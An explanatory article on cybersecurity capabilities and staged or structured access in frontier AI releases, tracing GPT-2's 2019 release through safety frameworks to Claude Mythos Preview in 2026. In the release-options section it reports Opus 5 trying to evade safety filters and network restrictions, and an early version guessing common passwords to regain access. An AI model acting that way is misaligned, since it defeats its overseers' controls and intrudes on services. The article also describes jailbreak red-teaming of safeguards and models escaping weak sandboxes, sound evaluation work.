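# Cybersecurity claims and staged access in frontier AI model releases

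## How an AI model becomes a security risk, and how its release can be limited

Staged access means releasing an AI model, or some of its abilities, to successive groups of users instead of to everyone at once. OpenAI used a form of it for its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Since early 2026, the leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have applied it to computer security. They present new models partly in terms of what the models can do against software and networks, and they limit who may use these abilities. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the aim was to let them fix flaws in code they control before the model, or one like it, became widely available.

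### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do something it should not. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, limits the term to flaws in the code. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of such flaws, also includes configuration and design decisions. An exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

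Suppose a hotel's booking program sets aside memory for a guest's name of up to forty letters, but the programmer forgot to check whether the name fits. A longer name spills into memory that the program uses for something else. Anyone who reads the code and notices the missing check has found a vulnerability, but at this point they can probably only crash the program. To read other guests' records, an attacker needs an input that leaves the memory in a state they can use, on a machine with protections against this kind of interference. Building that input is a separate job, and often much harder than finding the vulnerability.

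Red Hat's *Explaining Security Lingo* defines an attack as the use of an exploit to break a system's security policy. An attack therefore requires both a flaw and an exploit. It also requires access, since a vulnerability does no harm until someone able to exploit it can reach it, as the engineering association IEEE points out. Attackers can use flaws that others found, because many systems run for months without fixes that already exist. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. Attackers may also combine several flaws into what VulnCheck's *Knowledge Base* calls an exploit chain, which gives more access than any of the flaws would alone.

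AI models can be good at finding flaws but much weaker at exploiting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which the company gave its models about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects and asked them to find a flaw and take it as far towards an exploit as they could. Opus 5 got at least a crash on 79.4% of the targets, close to the 80% for Claude Mythos 5, a model under tighter restrictions. But Opus 5 produced only 4 complete exploits, against 13 for Mythos 5. In another test, which started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 built a full exploit in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. The test environment left out some of the browser's normal defences, so these results don't measure how often either model would succeed against Firefox as people use it.

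### Why developers cannot simply remove the skill

Anyone who notices the missing check in the hotel program can repair it or exploit it. Security specialists call this dual use, and it applies across cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives dual use as one reason that dangerous levels of skill are hard to define.

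Defenders, like attackers, build exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, attributes Mythos Preview's low number of false alarms partly to its skill at exploits. Two security companies with early access also used the model to see which minor flaws could combine into a serious one and should therefore be fixed first.

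Defenders benefit from the discovery of a flaw only when a fix reaches the machines at risk, and CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers where the people running the software have no remedy. Developers have therefore looked for activities that help one side more than the other. For Opus 5, Anthropic allows all users to search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write and repair software. It blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that customers receive, because attackers more often work without the source. This distinction is rough, since attackers can also read open-source code, and Anthropic accepts that some people examine binaries for harmless reasons.

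The skill appears to grow out of general ability, so removing it from the model to avoid such line-drawing would probably be hard. A model that can repair the hotel program has to recognise that a check is missing. Anthropic says in its launch post for Opus 5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it deliberately avoided training both that model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Yet Opus 4.8 got a result on 38.5% of open-source targets, and Opus 5 on 79.4%. The UK government's AI Security Institute concluded from its own tests that cyber skill is a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

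SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker ability to build exploits as a deliberate result of not training it on security tasks. That choice may have helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. DeepLearning.AI reported that Mythos Preview had no training on security tasks either, and that model was very good at exploits.

Developers have also tried to weaken a model's cyber skills directly. ITPro reported that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. The Frontier Model Forum describes methods of this kind, such as making a model unlearn chosen material, as still largely experimental and not widely used for cyber risks. More commonly, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place, so security depends heavily on who can access the model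 and what safeguards apply to their use.

### What the evidence at a launch can show

Developers usually support a claim about cyber skill with puzzles, simulated networks or flaws found in real software.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester hides a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model must break in and retrieve it. The AI Security Institute uses 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Success is unambiguous, and testers can reuse the same puzzles on every new model. But each puzzle isolates one skill, and the tester tells the model what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum adds that solutions to public puzzles may have been in the training data, and that developers equip their models with different tools, which makes scores from two companies hard to compare. Scores also stop distinguishing the best models once those models solve nearly every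 task. Epoch AI found that tests near this limit had hidden a real gap in exploit-building between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Unlike puzzles, ranges test whether a model can sustain a long plan and recover from mistakes.

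The institute's ranges are still easier targets than real companies because they have no active defenders, a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and it starts with access to the network. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded from this and other results only that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured business networks that it already has access to. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on these ranges, although it is clearly worse at writing exploits. One likely reason is that the institute builds its ranges around common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, which require less original exploit work.

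Failure on a range can also mislead. Mythos Preview at first could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the result was little evidence of how it would perform against industrial equipment. The institute later recorded success in 3 of 10 attempts. Larger computing budgets would probably raise scores further.

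Other testers have tried to make their tests more realistic. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, includes simulated employees and monitoring that responds to intruders. Its scores also need careful interpretation. Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5, taken from Anthropic's launch material in June, while the Opus 5 system card of July reports 47.0% for Mythos 5 on a subset of nine challenges.

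New flaws that a model finds in real software are harder to dismiss as evidence of its skill, because nobody planted them for a test, the model had no published solution to memorise, and the maintainers can confirm that the flaws exist. But a large number of discoveries does not by itself show that the model is better than the one before it. Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview offered partners up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI notes that a surge of discoveries could come from that spending as much as from new skill. A fair comparison would give an older model the same code and the same budget.

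The curl project, whose widely used code several AI scanners had already checked, comes closer to such a comparison than most. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it went further than earlier tools. Outsiders also have trouble checking a vulnerability count on launch day, because the details of the newest flaws are still secret. Under coordinated disclosure, finders report a vulnerability privately and give maintainers time to fix it before publication.

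### Testing the model and testing the blocks

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to obtain harmful behaviour from a model to test either its capabilities or its safeguards. Readers of a launch announcement can easily confuse the two kinds of test. Testers normally switch the safeguards off when they test capabilities, as Anthropic did in its own exploit tests of Opus 5. The results indicate what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, or what a user could do if the company lifted them.

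In safeguard red-teaming, testers try to defeat a model's blocks while they are switched on. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against the protected version of Opus 5, with up to 400 calls per task, and reported a very low success rate. It also hired outside firms, including Trajectory Labs, which spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from Gray Swan also failed after 150 attempts per task.

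These results are encouraging, but a hundred hours of expert work is little compared with what the public can try after launch, and Anthropic does not expect its blocks to be perfect. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test the whole system as users will encounter it, because safeguards that work separately can fail in combination. It also advises them to keep measuring the safeguards after release, because attackers learn over time.

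### Release options, from closed to open

Irene Solaiman, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), described a scale of six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that more closed releases limit risk but concentrate power. The release options that matter for cyber skills fit a similar scale.

| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | Whether access can end |
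|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | All use that it chooses to monitor | Yes, at once |
| Government or contracted testers | Named testers | Whatever the agreement provides, and the findings | Yes, usually when the test ends |
| Invited partners | Organisations that the developer selects | Use of its service, unless it has agreed not to keep data | Yes, for each partner |
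| Verified users | Applicants who pass a check of identity or purpose | Stored use, normally a condition of access | Yes, for each user |
| General release with some requests blocked | Anyone with an account | Requests and answers, within its data rules | Yes, for an account or the whole model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing on other people's machines | No |

Even internal use of a model carries some risk. While staff were trying out Opus 5, Anthropic caught it attempting to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. An early version that had lost its login to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Bringing in outside testers expands access slightly and gives the developer a second opinion. The AI Security Institute chose its own methods for testing Opus 5's cyber skills, and Anthropic published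 its findings word for word.

A developer that gives access by invitation can start with organisations whose software many people depend on, but it leaves out everyone it did not think of. Verification lets people and organisations apply for access. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had three levels. Individuals could apply only for the lowest, and Anthropic reviewed applicants for the highest together with the US government. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access it has granted. It generally keeps users' data to monitor for misuse, but some customers are exempt, which removes much of that oversight for them.

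These checks can fail. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fabricate credentials, people change employers, and legitimate organisations can contain insiders who mean harm. Strict requirements also tend to exclude small organisations that lack the staff to meet them.

Developers usually block requests in a general release with a safeguard classifier, a separate automated system that flags or blocks risky requests and answers. This allows one model to be released at two points on the scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms, with additional blocks on Fable, the version for general use.

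Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can neither observe its use nor recall it, and others can train away its refusals. However, Solaiman (2025) argued in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that an open model may be useless to people who lack the hardware or technical knowledge to run it, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach a mass audience, including people who intend harm.

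## 2019 to 2025: from GPT-2's staged release to written cyber thresholds

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a passage in coherent prose for a page or more. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, along with code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters.

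OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would be used to produce deceptive text. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It did not list finding or exploiting software flaws. OpenAI did draw on a precedent from computer security, however. It called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", also known as coordinated disclosure, and hoped to start a debate about publication in AI similar to the one in computer security.

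At first OpenAI had no timetable and promised only to discuss the strategy again after six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish the family of models from smallest to largest, with time between stages for people to study each one.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published code for generating text |
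| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | Published a technical report and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The date of the final release comes from Synced (2019), a news site that covered it that day.

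In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk of misuse than the smallest one but much less than the full model. It also believed that many others could already train a similar model. OpenAI therefore considered rivals' capabilities in its release decisions from the second stage on.

Outside groups used the pauses to test the models. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a disinformation team would. The Middlebury Institute's centre on extremism trained versions of GPT-2 on four ideologies and showed that they could produce propaganda. OpenAI estimated in August that a detector for machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work, but the one it published in November caught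 only about 95% of the full model's text.

As the last step, OpenAI released the full model, partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. In a further Cornell survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the earlier version, so OpenAI saw little added risk. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it accepted that it could not know of every threat. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI completed its plan anyway to give the field one full example of a staged release.

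The delay may be why nine months passed without observed misuse, but the model may also have been too weak to be worth abusing, or people may have abused it unnoticed. OpenAI had no comparison that could show which explanation was right. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, its 2019 report on the release, describes the benefit of the delay more modestly, as time to analyse risks and benefits while the models grew.

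### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers disliked the decision. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the founder of the Keras software library, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. The Next Web quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the results early under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had been allowed to see the large model. His complaint was about how OpenAI announced GPT-2, and it would apply even if the risk had been real.

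Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, took the risk seriously but doubted that secrecy would reduce it much. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he estimated that another group could train an equivalent model for roughly $100,000, including trial and error. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore give defenders at least a couple of months to prepare, as coordinated disclosure does for software flaws. But a government that wanted to flood an election with false stories could easily afford that sum, while many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard reached no conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the model.

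The estimate proved fairly accurate. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own text. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported his view alongside milder ones. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging had achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, similarly argued that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

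In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Stanford language researcher Hugh Zhang divided risky technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Zhang argued that society has to restrict access to the worst destructive technologies, but that it is better to publicise deceptive ones because they lose most of their power once people know what they can do, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

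This is a good argument about fake news, but it applies less well to cyber skills. Readers become more sceptical once they know that machines can write convincing articles, but a hotel that learns of a flaw in its booking software is no safer until someone fixes it. Delaying a release is therefore more useful when the concern is cyber skills, provided that people use the time to fix flaws.

### A controlled service instead of a download

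Each stage of GPT-2's release put out an open-weight model that OpenAI could not take back. A more gradual start does not guarantee control either. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and someone leaked the model's parameters 12 days later.

Shevlane (2022) named the alternative and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, people use an AI system through a controlled, arm's-length interaction and never receive enough information to rebuild or alter it. This is possible because a model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that does work when it runs on a computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

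This approach relies on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They include software features, such as a filter on the system's answers, and procedures, such as checking applicants or limiting how many requests each may send. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the first set, for instance by retraining the model. Shevlane thought a cloud service was the natural place for both, because the developer can watch how people use it, block those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

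OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was an early example of structured access. OpenAI approved users and applications, and it sorted uses into those that were generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It did this for both commercial and safety reasons. Shevlane classed the release of only GPT-2's small versions as "selective disclosure" rather than structured access. This method was crude because a smaller model is worse at everything, not just at dangerous tasks.

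Selective disclosure has a deeper problem when the information is practical know-how. Shevlane concluded that no amount of such information lets people achieve only the good ends. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it at all or found a substitute online and could use it fully.

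Shevlane answered the objection that closed releases concentrate power by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. In Shevlane's view, open release lets each person use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and those who are already powerful may gain most from it. The strength of this answer depends on the outside rules, because where there are none, the developer sets them. In 2022 Shevlane described the whole approach as still in its infancy.

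### Cyber skill becomes a threshold

Structured access gave developers a means of control but no rule for when to use it. In 2023 they began to write such rules into safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities in advance and set out what the company will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025.

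OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded cyber risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model counted as Medium if, for example, it made skilled operators more than twice as fast at important parts of an attack. OpenAI left the discovery of vulnerabilities out of the Low level because it thought building and using an exploit caused more of the harm than finding the flaw. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only High and Critical and reworded both.

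| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Without human help, the model finds and demonstrates valuable exploits against hardened targets, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
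| Critical | Without human help, it develops working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | The same, except that the zero-day exploits need only work in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| What High triggers | No release if the model still scores High with its safeguards in place | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
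| What Critical triggers | No further development if it still scores Critical with its safeguards in place | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

Hardened targets are systems with strong protection. The new wording of Critical is easier to meet and therefore more useful, since probably no model or person could break all software. High also became broader, because a model that attacks ordinary, reasonably protected companies at great scale could now qualify without producing the rare exploits described in the 2023 text.

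Under both versions, OpenAI can release a model that reaches High if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The document also leaves much of the measuring to judgement and, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, does not discuss the details of OpenAI's capability tests.

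OpenAI's safeguards could also depend partly on what its competitors do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserved the company's right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

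Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover the same danger more briefly. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Anthropic's entry described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic listed this ability as needing more investigation and had not yet set an exact threshold or the safeguards it would trigger. It committed to considering tiered access for models with advanced cyber skills. Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" applied to a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

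These thresholds differ in how easily an outsider could tell that a model had crossed them. Meta described an outcome that someone could test, in which a model by itself breaks into a company-sized network protected according to best practice. Google DeepMind's wording requires an estimate of how much real-world harm would follow. Anthropic's depends on the word "significantly", and the Forum acknowledged that companies had not agreed on what such words mean.

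The Forum nevertheless saw agreement on two dangers: models that let people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks on their own. It also noted that most frameworks concentrated on low-skilled attackers and generally set no threshold for how much a model might help expert, well-funded groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm.

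OpenAI assessed several models as High during 2026, and Astra became its first model at Critical, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

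### Giving defenders a head start

Thresholds help developers decide when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, but not who should still get access to it. In 2025, researchers proposed a strategy called differential access, in which developers shape access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. They criticised existing practice for asking mainly how people might misuse a capability, and too rarely whether important defenders could use it safely.

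The strategy has three forms. A developer promotes access to low-risk abilities by opening the model to everyone or by paying and helping chosen defenders to adopt it. It manages access to medium-risk abilities by checking who its customers are and controlling which abilities each can use. It denies access to the most dangerous abilities by default and admits only a few defenders under close supervision, though in the extreme case only the developer and governments would have the model.

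To choose among these, a developer first assesses what the model can do for each side, including what others might build on top of it. Then it sets a concrete goal, such as fewer vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. It judges them by how much other people depend on them and whether they can keep a powerful tool secure. The maker of booking software used by thousands of hotels would rank high on the first criterion and perhaps on the second. A single small hotel would rank low on both, and would probably benefit more from the maker's fixes than from access to the model.

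It is harder to decide what access to give hospitals and other essential services with weak security teams, because they need help badly but may be unable to guard the tool. Here the proposal relies on intermediaries. One of its four sample schemes would give many start-ups and established suppliers early access and financial incentives to build protection for critical infrastructure. In another, a government or other operator would keep a very capable model to itself and use it to run realistic test attacks on organisations that asked for them. The remaining two are closer to what AI companies later did. One would give a large number of vetted security researchers monitored access to abilities such as writing exploits. In the other, a small group of trusted organisations would work with the developer to find flaws and improve the detection of attacks.

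The proposal addresses several drawbacks of restricting access. Attackers may use open models that are only slightly behind, steal a better one, or, if they are a foreign intelligence service, build their own. If defenders have no access in the meantime, the restriction makes things worse. Tight access also limits how many systems get repaired, and detailed controls are expensive to run and may need new technology. The proposal's answer is to loosen access as similar abilities become common, and to combine the three forms where no single one fits. That seems right, but it requires the developer to forecast how long its lead over the attackers' tools will last, which is difficult.

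### The warnings of late 2025

Two announcements at the end of 2025 made the matter urgent. In November, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which the attackers used its model Claude to do much of the hacking. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, which it said had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The frameworks had paid little attention to state-backed attackers. Because these attackers used a commercial service, Anthropic could monitor them and close their accounts, but this structured access allowed it to stop the campaign only after it had started.

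On 10 December, OpenAI warned about its own future products in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). It reported that success on capture-the-flag puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and said it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

It also described High differently than its framework did. A model would qualify if it could develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites. The April framework had referred to automating operations. Assistance is a lower bar, so a model might qualify under the later description but not under the framework's.

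OpenAI planned to offer such models with safeguards. It would train them to refuse clear abuse, monitor their use, and block some answers or send requests to a less capable model. It was also testing Aardvark, a tool that searches code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, with a limited group of users. It announced a trusted access programme that would give qualifying users working on cyberdefence stronger capabilities than others. The company had not yet decided which capabilities to offer broadly and which to restrict.

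## April 2026: what Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos Preview, and what outsiders found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, four months after OpenAI warned that its own next models might reach the High threshold for cyber risk. The same day, Anthropic published a technical post about the model's cyber skills and a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards). Part of the argument that followed was about claims that appear in neither document.

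### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to. They reported that it had combined four flaws in one browser into an exploit that escaped both of the browser's sandboxes, the compartments that stop a malicious web page that takes over part of a browser from reaching the rest of the computer. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to look overnight for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit by morning.

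Many reports reduced this to a single judgment about the whole model. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that Anthropic had decided the model was "too dangerous to release to the public". *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) said that the company "claims" the model is too powerful for general release.

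In the system card, Anthropic said only that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. That is consistent with the policy in January, when Anthropic had not yet set an exact threshold for cyber skills.

Anthropic's argument was mostly about timing. In its announcement, which Willison quoted, the company predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run but feared a "tumultuous" period first, so Anthropic gave selected organisations a head start. The company did not plan to release this model to everyone, but it hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better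 safeguards.

Another common version of the claim, that the model had found thousands of zero-days in every major operating system and browser, combined two separate statements by Carlini and colleagues in the technical post. They claimed thousands of further vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in open-source and commercial software. Their statement about every major operating system and browser described how widely the model could succeed. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, correctly objected that the system card's cybersecurity chapter contains no count of zero-days, but the technical post does contain one.

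### How Anthropic tested the model

The researchers placed each program, with its source code, in an isolated container without internet access. They gave Mythos Preview a short, general instruction to find a vulnerability in the program. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected vulnerabilities, and then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file.

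A fresh copy of the model then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important, which filtered out trivial problems that almost no user would meet. Anthropic hired security professionals to confirm the most severe flaws before it informed the maintainers. Carlini and colleagues said that the model almost always worked without human help after the first instruction.

Anthropic's researchers preferred to test Claude Mythos Preview on unknown flaws because standard tests had become too easy for it and it could pass them from memory. When they asked it to exploit some older Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to already published explanations.

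These searches took many attempts. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers said this figure means little because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Not every showcased flaw was dangerous. Years of automated testing had missed a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to build a working exploit for it.

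Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model, on two tests. In one, the models tried to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' JavaScript code. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

In the other test, the researchers gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the results on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 got as far as the third level once. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets.

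The gap was much smaller at the two lowest levels, where Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. Even in Anthropic's data, then, the model had improved far more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

### Findings that nobody outside could check

When Anthropic published these claims, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Coordinated disclosure kept the rest secret, so outsiders could examine only a handful of examples.

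Anthropic estimated the number of serious vulnerabilities from a sample. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if this held for the remaining findings, they had more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high severity. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch and stressed how few reports people had checked.

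Anthropic sent its validators the findings that looked most severe, so the 198 reports they reviewed may not represent the others. The sample's size is less of a problem, since a random sample of that size would place the true rate within about five percentage points of 89%. Anthropic also paid the validators, and a maintainer might not agree with the model even where a contractor did.

Later reviews support part of the estimate. On its public disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. The findings came from several Claude models, not only Mythos Preview. The firms counted a finding as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer was unlikely to fix it because it posed no realistic threat. Most of the findings were therefore real bugs, but the figure does not show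 how many were serious.

Anthropic published 15 hashes to make itself accountable for the details it was withholding. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Anyone who has the document can repeat the calculation, but nobody can in practice recover the text from the hash or produce a different text with the same hash. The withheld documents covered two browser exploits, flaws in encryption software and a way to bypass a phone's lock screen, among other things.

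Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to its document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after telling the affected party. Readers could then verify that the company had held exactly that document in April. A hash does not prove that the document is correct, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hashed file could be empty. The 15 hashes also did not cover the thousands of other findings.

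In mid-July the post still showed the hashes without the documents. The deadline for anything Anthropic had reported on launch day would have fallen on 20 August. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 7,349 hashes and gave details of the flaws whose disclosure period had ended, but it did not show whether Anthropic had published the documents behind the 15 hashes from April.

### The British government's tests

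The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own tests, so it could check the model's ability without seeing Anthropic's secret findings. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

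Because the range has no active defenders, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks that it already had access to. The system card reports that outside testers asked the model to escape from a correctly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. The model found no new way out, although it was very good at using known flaws and configuration mistakes to escape from weaker sandboxes.

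In May, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved later in training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview.

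Epoch AI found that some comparisons that put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview had used the early version of Mythos, while Anthropic's partners had received the stronger one. AISI's first results therefore probably understated what those partners could do.

AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate the previous November of a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above either trend.

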